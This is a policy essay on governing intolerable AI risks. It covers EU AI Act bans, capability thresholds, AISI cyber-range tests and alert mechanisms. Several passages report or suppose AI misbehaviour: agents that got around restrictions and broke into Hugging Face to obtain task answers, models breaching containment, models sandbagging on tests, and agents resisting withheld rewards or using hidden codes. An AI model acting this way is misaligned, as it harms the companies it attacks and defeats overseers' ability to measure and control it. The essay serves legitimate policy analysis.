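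Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 percent of AI experts wanted third parties to set limits on intolerable risk. Raman and colleagues, who wrote for a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, also want affected communities to take part. They point out that a rich country might withstand damage to its infrastructure that would be catastrophic for a poor one.

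Elected legislators have the best claim to make the final choice because voters can remove them, but they have their own conflicts of interest. At another session of the 2025 Athens Roundtable, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed bans on AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records that participants expected governments to claim national security exemptions in order to win a race with their rivals. A published rule makes such exemptions easier to see. Legislators could set the rule after public consultation, and the rating group could then report which technologies break it.

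Under this arrangement, legislators weigh benefits when they choose the rule, since a strict limit will keep some useful products off the market. After that, a company can't escape a verdict by showing that its agent is popular.

Choices that look technical can also involve value judgements. Suppose the rule forbids a model that raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task by 10 percentage points or more. A study estimates the increase at 8 points, with a margin of error from 3 to 13. The model passes if the group uses the 8-point estimate and fails if it uses the upper end of the range. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study when the margin of error includes the limit, but someone still has to decide whether the company can sell the model in the meantime.

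### Four ways to draw the line

| Method | What makes a technology unacceptable | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned practices | It matches a description in the rules | Companies know in advance what is illegal | New designs may not match any description |
| Capability threshold | A model shows a dangerous skill in a test | It can work before release | Skill is only a rough guide to harm |
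| Limit on expected harm | The estimated harm exceeds a fixed number | It allows comparison with other risks | It needs reliable estimates |
| Gap between risk and preparedness | Risk exceeds preparedness by a fixed amount | It takes society's defences into account | It compares two different scales |

Participants at the Athens Roundtable mostly discussed lists of what to ban, but did not fully agree. Some would ban particular uses, such as letting AI decide criminal sentences or launch nuclear weapons by itself. Others would ban types of behaviour, such as models updating their own weights (the numbers that training produces) without human control, or communicating in hidden codes.

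One proposal that might apply to the bill-paying agent would keep advanced models from controlling critical infrastructure or "large-scale financial services". AI could recommend actions in these areas but never carry them out without a person. An agent handling one household's bank account is hardly large-scale, but a million agents built on the same model might be, because a single flaw could misdirect many payments on the same day. The rule would need to specify whether it counts agents separately or together.

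Participants also objected that any limit on self-improvement would be somewhat arbitrary, since AI companies already use AI to improve other AI systems. That is a weak reason to have no limit, because speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary and they save lives. A more serious objection is that compliance may be hard to verify. An inspector may not be able to tell whether the person who approves an agent's actions reads them, and a ban on hidden codes achieves little if nobody can detect the codes.

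### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Raman and colleagues' broad definition of intolerable risks includes severe harm to public safety and human rights, economic loss, and unwelcome changes to a society's values, whether from deliberate misuse, accidents or a chain of failures. They propose thresholds in eight areas, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and mass unemployment.

Their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is typical. A model crosses this threshold if it is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals for planning and carrying out an attack. Researchers can test this with an uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others without it.

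Raman and colleagues warn against judging a new model's risk only by comparing it with models already on the market. If each release were allowed to raise an attacker's chance of success by 5 percent over the previous one, ten releases could raise it by 63 percent, even though each one passed the comparison.

They also recommend a margin of safety, because testers may miss some of a model's abilities. For models that anyone can download and modify, they give the example of a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. They would ignore a model's built-in safeguards when applying some thresholds, because users can often get around them or train them away. But they don't want the threshold so low that any detectable increase in danger breaches it, because developers would then have a reason to stop looking for small increases.

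These principles for setting thresholds are sound, but the thresholds are less developed. Raman and colleagues leave others to set most of the numbers, and they don't call for an immediate halt at every threshold. One of their thresholds for discrimination is a result worse than "acceptable industry standards", which lets companies decide what is acceptable after all. They also say that the threshold for autonomy should come several levels before a model can copy itself, yet their table lists self-replication as a threshold.

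A model can also cross a capability threshold without anyone noticing. A model crosses one of the autonomy thresholds when it carries out open-ended research tasks that contribute to critical steps in improving models. The Athens participants said something similar was already happening inside AI companies. Anyone who sets such a threshold should therefore specify who checks it and what happens when a model crosses it.

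### Limits on expected harm

Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on the risk of very rare accidents. According to Behrens and Özcan, US operators must show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. The French limit for reactor failure is 1 in 100,000, ten times stricter than the US limit for core damage. In aviation, US rules require the chance of a critical system failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour.

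Britain relies less on fixed numbers for nuclear plants. Operators must reduce risks as far as economically and technically feasible, and may stop only when a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Drug regulators weigh benefits against side effects, and can revise their decision as doctors report what happens to patients after the drug's release.

A limit on the risk from each machine doesn't limit the total harm from all of them. If 100 reactors each exactly met the US limit on the risk of core damage, one would suffer such damage every 100 years on average. If a regulator allowed AI agents one wrong payment in 100,000, and agents made 10 million payments a day, the rule would permit 100 wrong payments a day. The group would need a limit on total losses as well, or the harm would grow with the number of users even if every agent stayed within the rules.

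Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so very different risks can have the same expected harm. A bank that makes 100 wrong payments of $400 every day loses $40,000 a day. A 1 in 25,000 daily chance of a $1 billion theft has the same expected cost. Many people would reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second, because a bank can refund small losses but might collapse after a huge one. A rule based only on expected harm would treat the two risks as equal.

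The method also depends on honest evidence from companies. Two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people, after an automated system reacted to false sensor data and forced them into dives. Aviation had some of the world's strictest numerical limits at the time, but Behrens and Özcan note that Boeing had not shared critical information about the system with regulators or pilots. For AI, expected harm is a practical measure for payments, which banks can count, but a poor one for catastrophes that have never happened.

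### Comparing risk with preparedness

The Berkeley recommendations contain part of a gap rule. Raman and colleagues suggest starting with risks against which society has few feasible defences. They would set a firm limit earlier for biological and similar weapons than for cyberattacks, because engineers can repair software faster and more cheaply than a country can build physical defences. One of their thresholds for cyberattacks is reached when AI changes attackers' methods faster than defences can develop. A model could therefore cross that threshold without becoming more capable, if defenders fell behind.

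A gap rule subtracts the preparedness score from the risk score. It's the only one of the four methods under which the same agent can be acceptable in a country with fast, careful banks and unacceptable in a country without them.

But subtraction treats both scores as if they used the same units. A technology with a risk score of 3 and a preparedness score of 1 has a gap of 2, and so does one that scores 9 and 7. The first might be a minor nuisance that nobody has prepared for, while the second could kill thousands of people despite good defences. The gap rule therefore needs a lower limit, below which the group ignores risks, and an upper limit, above which harms are so severe or irreversible that good preparation isn't enough.

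The four methods also suit different harms. A list works well for practices with little or no legitimate use. A capability threshold works well for dangers that a government must stop before release. A limit on expected harm needs plenty of data. The gap rule is best for useful technologies, such as agents that handle money, whose damage depends heavily on other institutions.

### The EU's list of banned practices

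The European Union uses a list. Article 5 of its AI Act now bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
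- recognising emotions in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The first eight bans took effect in February 2025. Several have exceptions. Police may still use live facial recognition to look for a missing person, for example, and employers may use emotion recognition for safety reasons.

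No ban on the list refers to an agent's autonomy or permissions. The bans on manipulation and exploitation could apply if a company built an agent to trick confused elderly people into making payments, but none of the bans covers an agent that pays a forged invoice without proper checks.

Under Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission must assess once a year whether the list of banned uses needs changing and report its findings to Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The Commission can add uses to the separate "high-risk" list itself, within limits, but changing the list of bans takes a new law, so elected politicians still decide which uses are unacceptable.

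Article 112 also requires the EU's AI Office to develop, with public participation, an objective method for evaluating risk levels and adding systems to these lists. A standing group's ratings would fit well into that method. The group could show each year which technologies had come closest to an agreed limit, and lawmakers would decide whether to ban them.

### How the ban on nudification apps became law

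Nudification apps use AI to produce realistic nude or sexual images of real people. The European Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, was meant to simplify the AI Act. In early 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people who had not consented. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) linked the EU's ban on nudification apps to the resulting outrage.

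On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a position that included a ban on nudification tools. The vote was 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May, and both formally approved the law in June. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*. The ban began to apply on 2 December.

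The ban therefore took effect just over eight months after Parliament's vote. That was quick, partly because lawmakers could add the ban to a bill they were already debating. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A working group that found a dangerous new kind of agent could not count on a suitable bill already being under debate.

The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions the duty to keep Article 5 under review and says that these systems have come into widespread use since lawmakers adopted the Act. The review gave lawmakers a legal reason to revisit the list, but public anger seems to have made it urgent.

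Lawmakers based the ban on a qualitative judgement of harm, not a numerical estimate. They described the images as sexual violence and abuse, mainly against women, and pointed to lasting psychological harm and the ease of producing such images in large numbers. That judgement was enough because an app whose purpose is to undress people in images without their consent has no benefit that legislators need to weigh. The bill-paying agent is harder to judge because the permission it needs to pay the rent also lets it send money to a thief.

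General image generators posed a harder problem for the drafters because they have many legitimate uses. The law bans a provider from selling or launching a system in two cases:

1. Producing the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

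Lawmakers consider safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or make it sufficiently less likely. An illegal image generator could therefore become legal once its provider adds filters that work. Developers may still build the underlying technical capability. Users break the rule only if they use an AI system for the purpose of making the forbidden images. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

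This second case would be a good model for agents. A law could ban agents that pay bills without approval unless they had proven safeguards, such as spending limits or checks on new payees. Unlike the gap rule, this ban would depend only on the provider's safeguards, not on what banks do.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for measuring whether the ban works. For this audit, published two months before the ban took effect, the researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the Parliament's female members.

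The wording matters because they found live manipulated images of only eight members, all women. They also found the names of 22 members on gateway sites, which link a nudification tool to a page about a particular person. Many of the remaining cases were search results for pages that might have lost their content or never had any. An audit next year should report the live images and gateway pages separately, since old search results could keep the total high even if the ban were working.

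Shultz and colleagues wanted the new rules to cover gateway sites and the misuse of models that anyone can download and modify. The ban is likely to be weakest against these models because users can remove the provider's safeguards. Lawmakers anticipated part of this problem by requiring corrective measures that are reasonable given how a provider distributed its system, but they can't require a provider to recall copies it no longer controls.

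### The case for banning some agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for a ban in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They wanted governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", which choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. One of the co-authors was Yoshua Bengio. Their argument has four main premises:

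1. An agent that maximises a reward over the long term has a reason to stop people from withholding that reward.
2. A sufficiently capable agent might succeed, with catastrophic results.
3. Tests can't rule this out. An agent may behave well because it recognises a test, and a test that gave it a real chance to escape human control would itself be dangerous.
4. Nobody has another reliable way to show that such an agent is safe.

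The first premise is convincing for an agent that maximises a long-term reward. Today's agents fit that description less well. Developers usually train them on text first and then on tasks with a definite end, and it is unclear whether they pursue any one goal from task to task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did get around restrictions, but they did so to get the answers to a task, which isn't evidence of a plan to secure future rewards.

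The premise about tests has gained support since 2024. Raman and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. They write that if a model can reliably tell a test from real use, it may become impossible to measure its dangerous capabilities accurately.

Even if all four premises are true, justifying a ban also requires a judgement that a catastrophe of unknown probability outweighs the benefits of these agents. That judgement is reasonable when the harm would be irreversible, but it depends on values, and experts can't settle it by studying agents more closely.

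A ban would also need a workable definition of "sufficiently capable". Cohen and colleagues proposed that regulators estimate the resources needed to build a dangerous agent and that they control those resources. But as training gets cheaper, regulators would have to keep lowering their threshold, which would bring more developers under the rule.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people rise as they give a system more control, and that partly autonomous systems offer a better balance of risks and benefits. The highest level on its scale of autonomy is an agent that can write and run its own code without human constraints. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

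In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked other sources and found no attack. The false alarm shows why a computer should not be able to launch a nuclear weapon without a person's approval. It is weaker evidence for requiring approval in ordinary software, where a mistake may cost $400 and the person may approve an action without reading it.

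More human control doesn't always reduce risk, either. The Boeing pilots were in the cockpit but lacked the information they needed. A defensive system that waits for approval may act too late when an attack on a computer network unfolds in seconds. Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is therefore most persuasive where a person has the time and information to correct the system and a mistake would be hard to undo.

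### The case for ordinary safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because businesses must change how they work and learn to trust the systems. They would rather build resilience than ban the development or spread of powerful models, and they favour familiar controls such as audits, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs.

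One of their arguments is that a model often lacks the context to recognise harm. A persuasive email might be part of an honest sales campaign or an attempt to steal a password, and the model that writes it may not have enough information to distinguish the two. Email filters and banks have more context, so defences belong there too. The argument fits the forged invoice well, because a bank can check a payee's identity even after criminals have fooled the agent.

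Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an agent would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it control over something critical. The events of 2026 count against this, because OpenAI let its agents continue a test after an alarm, and the agents attacked another company without anyone having decided to trust them with such power. But the incident supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, since tighter access controls and a faster response might have prevented the break-in.

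In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption, pointing out that many professionals had started using chatbots before their employers or regulators approved them. Agents with users' credentials could spread the same way, because a customer can hand over a password without asking the bank. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with researchers who expect much faster progress. Despite their different forecasts, both sides agreed that AI shouldn't make important decisions or control critical systems.

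Others would rely more on liability. Liability works well for losses that a court can trace and a company can afford to repay, such as a $400 payment to a thief. No company could compensate the victims of a severe epidemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent one.

The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers took a middle position in November 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends letting lower-risk applications develop more quickly, while high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse deployments need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. Reversibility deserves the most weight of these criteria, because society must prevent harms it cannot repair.

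None of the proposed bans clearly covers the bill-paying agent. It plans only a few steps at a time, so it isn't the long-term planner that Cohen and colleagues describe. It would reach the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale only if it could write and run its own code without constraints. Its mistakes are mostly financial, and banks can reverse some of them, so a gap rule suits it better than a permanent ban.

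### A verdict on the bill-paying agent

Suppose legislators consider a technology unacceptable if its risk score exceeds the country's preparedness score by 2 or more. The rule and all the scores are invented. The country still scores 8 for low vulnerability, 2 for coping capacity and 8 for adaptive capacity.

With the arithmetic mean, preparedness is 6.00 and the gap is 7.04 − 6.00 = 1.04, so the agent is acceptable. With the geometric mean, preparedness is 5.04 and the gap is 7.04 − 5.04 = 2.00, so the agent is unacceptable. The verdicts differ only because of the averaging method, since the information about the agent and the banks is the same in both cases.

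Legislators or the group must therefore fix the method before anyone scores a product, because whoever chooses it afterwards can also choose the verdict. They must also fix the order of the risk elements, because reversing it lowers the risk score to 4.96 and removes the gap. The wording of the rule can also change the verdict. The unrounded gap is 2.002, so a rule that rounded to two decimal places and required a gap of "more than 2" would let the agent pass.

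The group should report that the agent is unacceptable under the rule, but that a tiny change in one score would reverse the verdict. If the experts gave coping capacity 2.01 instead of 2, the gap would fall to 1.99, just below the limit.

The verdict should also be able to lapse when conditions improve. But if it lapsed as soon as the gap fell below 2, an agent near the limit could be banned in spring, legal in autumn and banned again the next spring. To avoid this, legislators could require a gap of 1.5 or less before they lift a verdict.

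| Change after the verdict | Risk | Preparedness (geometric mean) | Gap | Does the verdict lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.04 | 5.04 | 2.00 | No |
| Adaptive capacity rises from 8 to 9 | 7.04 | 5.24 | 1.80 | No |
| Coping capacity rises from 2 to 3 | 7.04 | 5.77 | 1.27 | Yes |
| The agent's hijacking score falls from 8 to 7 | 6.52 | 5.04 | 1.48 | Yes |

This verdict would be lifted if banks recovered stolen money modestly faster, or if the agent were somewhat harder to hijack, so the banks and the developer would both know what they had to improve. Better long-term plans wouldn't be enough, because even a perfect 10 for adaptive capacity would leave a gap of 1.61.

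While the verdict stands, it should apply only to this kind of agent in this country. A company could still sell a version that asks the user to approve every payment, because that version belongs in a different category. Legislators could also allow narrow exemptions, as governments do for banned chemicals under the Montreal Protocol.

A technology can become unacceptable again after an earlier verdict against it has lapsed. Suppose the banks improve and the gap falls to 1.27, but criminals then find a much easier way to hijack the agent, which raises its score for that element from 8 to 10. Its risk score would rise to 8.08 and the gap to 2.31. The agent would then be unacceptable again, even though the banks would be better prepared than when the group first ruled against it.

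## Raising alerts, timing reviews and getting findings acted on

If criminals find an easier way to hijack AI agents that pay bills, a group that reviews those agents twice a year may not notice for months. The group therefore needs triggers for early reviews and an authority that must respond to its alerts.

### How fast a rating can age

In April 2026 an AI model completed The Last Ones for the first time. This test, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and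 the model wasn't penalized for setting off security alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

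AISI also spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. On 1 December AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

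| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network again had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Twelve successes in twelve runs also don't prove that a model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty. Even so, if a group had rated AI hacking in March on the assumption that no model could take over a weakly defended network, that assumption would have been wrong within weeks.

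AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". A test that takes five months to build and is beaten the first time it is used can't be used to rank later models. A rating group should pay for the next test before models beat the current one.

Publishing also takes time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it, but published the results about two weeks after the release. A rating based on public evidence would have come out after the model did.

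### A calendar and a list of triggers

The IPCC's full assessments take years, and even its special reports are slow. Governments requested a report on 1.5 °C of warming in December 2015, and the IPCC published it in October 2018. That pace is tolerable in climate science, where findings usually stay roughly right for years.

The *International AI Safety Report* is much faster. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between, one on capabilities and risks in October and one on safeguards in November. The updates were a good idea, because they let the writers correct the report without revising every chapter. But the second edition was only about two months old when Mythos completed The Last Ones, and nothing obliged anyone to reconsider it.

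A workable rule for a rating group would be a full review of each technology every six months, plus an early review whenever one of these things happens:

- A model passes a test that no model had passed before, or passes the hardest available test every time.
- Someone reports a serious incident or near miss of a kind that isn't in the technology's file.
- A developer gives a product wider permissions or removes a point where a person had to approve its actions.
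- A defence fails, or a new one starts working. Banks might begin to recall instant payments, for example.
- A third of the group's members ask for a review.

Suppose the group held its regular reviews on 1 January and 1 July. Without the triggers, it would have waited this long to reconsider the events of 2026:

| Event | Wait for the next regular review |
|---|---|
| Mythos completes The Last Ones, April | Two to three months |
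| Mythos completes Cooling Tower, mid-May | Seven weeks |
| The public learns of the Hugging Face breach, 21 July | More than five months |
| AISI publishes the Zero Energy results, 1 December | One month |

An early review should be narrow so that a small staff can finish it. If criminals discover a new way to hijack AI agents that pay bills, the group can rescore only the element affected, publish a provisional rating within two weeks and leave the other elements until the regular review. Regular reviews are still necessary because a danger that grows in small steps may never trigger an early one. The group should also publish reviews that leave a rating unchanged, so that readers know it has been checked.

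### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union already has a permanent panel of AI experts with a formal power to issue alerts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

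If enough qualified people apply, each country in the EU and the wider European Economic Area gets one to three members, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. Going by the European Commission's list, 49 members are nationals of these countries. The other 11 include Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, is a member too.

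Members may not work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest, whereas critics of the UN panel looked for its members' declarations and could not find them. Past jobs don't disqualify anyone, and one member, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI until 2024.

The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair after the panel's members recommend them by majority vote. They chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, runs the secretariat with the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure, so it isn't fully independent of the office it is supposed to alert.

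The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped human control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI systems that improve themselves. It then contributed questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. The panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November. At that meeting, almost six months after their appointment, members were still deciding the scope of their first work on cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

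### From a member's concern to the Commission's response

The European Commission's *Article 90* gives the text of the AI Act's provision on "qualified alerts". Together with the 2025 regulation, it sets out this route:

1. A member suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. Members can start preparing an alert at any time without asking the Commission.
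2. The panel gathers evidence. The chair can ask for a hearing if three members want one. If a third of the panel agrees, the member in charge of a task can also ask the AI Office to demand documents from the company. The office may refuse, but has to give reasons.
3. The members write the alert. It must name a contact at the company and set out the facts and the reasons for concern.
4. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which is 31 when the panel is full.
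5. The panel sends the alert through a secure system, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
6. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to act or to close the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until it has an answer.
7. If the office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model, or require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Three panel members advise on these measures.

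No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026. Outsiders can't rule out a confidential alert, because the regulation doesn't clearly require the Commission to publish them. The Commission had already begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, so an alert about their known incidents might have added little.

The two-week deadline is the best part of this design. Without one, a rating group could wait months for officials to decide whether to act on its warning. But the deadline covers only that decision, and an evaluation may take much longer. The AI Office also doesn't have to explain why it closes an alert, although it must explain why it refuses a request for documents. That seems backwards, since ignoring a warning can do more damage than withholding documents.

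The way members are paid may also discourage alerts. The Commission pays them for tasks that the AI Office requests, so a member who prepares an alert unprompted is apparently not paid for it.

The panel's alerts also cover models but not the permissions that companies give to agents, and the panel has no duty to find out whether banks are ready. A standing group would have to cover agents' permissions and banks' readiness as well.

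An alert's usefulness depends on the office that receives it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It is also uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a company's own tests, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The following month, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check companies' statements about their own models. This second request matters more for a rating group, because a panel that relies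 on companies' answers will rarely find what a company has missed.

### Grades that come with instructions

An EU alert has no grades, so officials can't tell from its form how worried the experts are. WHO used three grades for coronavirus variants and asked governments to take action at each one. The table summarises the definitions WHO adopted in March 2023.

| Grade | What put a variant there | What WHO asked of governments |
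|---|---|---|
| Variant under monitoring | Genetic changes that might matter and early signs of faster growth, with unclear effects | Watch for it and share genetic sequences |
| Variant of interest | Changes that experts knew or expected to matter, faster growth in more than one world region, and rising cases or other signs of a global risk | Report to WHO, share sequences and study its effects |
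| Variant of concern | All of that, plus more severe disease, serious strain on health systems, or much weaker vaccine protection against severe disease | Report the first cases under the International Health Regulations, share sequences and investigate further |

An advisory group of scientists assessed the evidence, and WHO could move a variant by more than one grade at once. South Africa reported Omicron on 24 November 2021. WHO put it under monitoring that day and declared it a variant of concern two days later, skipping the middle grade. Delta took far longer, with the earliest known samples coming from India in October 2020 and WHO making it a variant of interest only in April 2021 and a variant of concern in May. The early evidence differed in strength, and scientists and officials were also more alert by late 2021, having seen what a new variant could do.

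WHO also downgraded variants when others displaced them. It reclassified Alpha, Beta and Gamma as previously circulating variants in March 2022, and Delta three months later. A group that rates AI risks also needs to downgrade those that are no longer urgent, or its list of urgent warnings will only grow.

Before March 2023, a coronavirus variant of interest could become a variant of concern just by spreading more easily. That test had become too easy to pass, since any variant that displaces its rivals must have some advantage over them. WHO therefore tied the top grade to severe illness and to whether society's defences, such as hospitals and vaccines, were failing. AI models pose the same problem, because nearly every new one beats its predecessor on some test. If every record triggered the highest alert, officials would soon stop reading the alerts.

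A serious weakness of WHO's requests was that governments could respond to a grade with measures WHO had not asked for. Within days of South Africa's report, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa, although WHO advised against blanket bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for detecting the variant quickly. A company that reports a near miss with its AI agents could also feel punished if regulators banned its product and left alone competitors that reported nothing.

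A rating group could attach a request and a limit to each grade. For AI agents that pay bills, the group might ask banks to count disputed payments at the lowest grade. At the middle grade, it might ask the regulator for an answer within two weeks and developers for their logs. At the highest, it might recommend a temporary cap on payments made without approval, for every agent with the same weakness, not only those of the company that reported it.

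### Why a court rejected the MetLife finding

Officials can ignore advice that does not require a definite response. After the Zero Energy tests, for example, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*), but they did not have to tell the agency whether they had. Findings have more influence when a named authority must respond by a set date, or when they feed into a scheduled decision, as under the Montreal Protocol. But if findings have legal force, the companies they affect can sue.

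The Financial Stability Oversight Council is a standing body of US financial regulators that Congress created in 2010 after the banking crisis. If financial distress at a company that isn't a bank could threaten the stability of the whole financial system, the council can designate that company, which requires the Federal Reserve to supervise it more strictly. A designation needs the support of two-thirds of the council's voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, and the council must reconsider it at least once a year.

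In December 2014, after reviewing the company for about 17 months, the council designated MetLife, the largest life insurer in the United States. It gave more than 300 pages of reasons. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington overturned the designation. She found three main faults:

- The council's own guidance, from 2012, had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife, the council assumed the distress and studied only what would follow. It didn't admit that it had changed its method.
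- The guidance also defined a threat to stability as damage severe enough to hurt the wider economy. The council described ways MetLife's losses might spread, but didn't estimate how large they would be or whether other firms could bear them.
- The council had refused to consider what stricter regulation would cost MetLife. The judge relied on a Supreme Court decision from the year before, about pollution from power plants, which required an agency to consider costs when deciding whether regulation was "appropriate".

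The council had a reasonable case on likelihood. Congress had asked whether a company's distress *could* threaten the system, and regulators may want to prepare for a collapse that looks improbable, as those of 2008 did. An appeals court might have agreed, but the Trump administration dropped the government's appeal in January 2018. By the end of that year, no company still had this kind of designation.

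The ruling is still a useful warning for anyone who rates AI. A group that promises separate scores for likelihood and severity can't leave out likelihood for one frightening technology without first changing its published method. The law that creates the group should also state whether the group must weigh costs. If legislators weigh the benefits of AI agents when they set the limit, the law should make clear that the group doesn't weigh them again for each company. Otherwise a judge may send the group's verdict back.

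### The withdrawals of June 2026

The US government has also acted against AI models within days. The June 2026 executive order that called for the voluntary testing framework stated that it did not create any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

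In October 2026 an analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the administration's framework a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on it. A company that wants to launch a model therefore can't look up the test it has to pass.

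Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether officials treat companies alike. The day before the withdrawals, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. There may be good reasons to treat the two models differently, such as weaker safeguards on one of them, but outsiders can't judge reasons they haven't seen. American export control law also exempts these decisions from most of the court review that federal agencies ordinarily face, so Anthropic would have had a harder time in court than MetLife.

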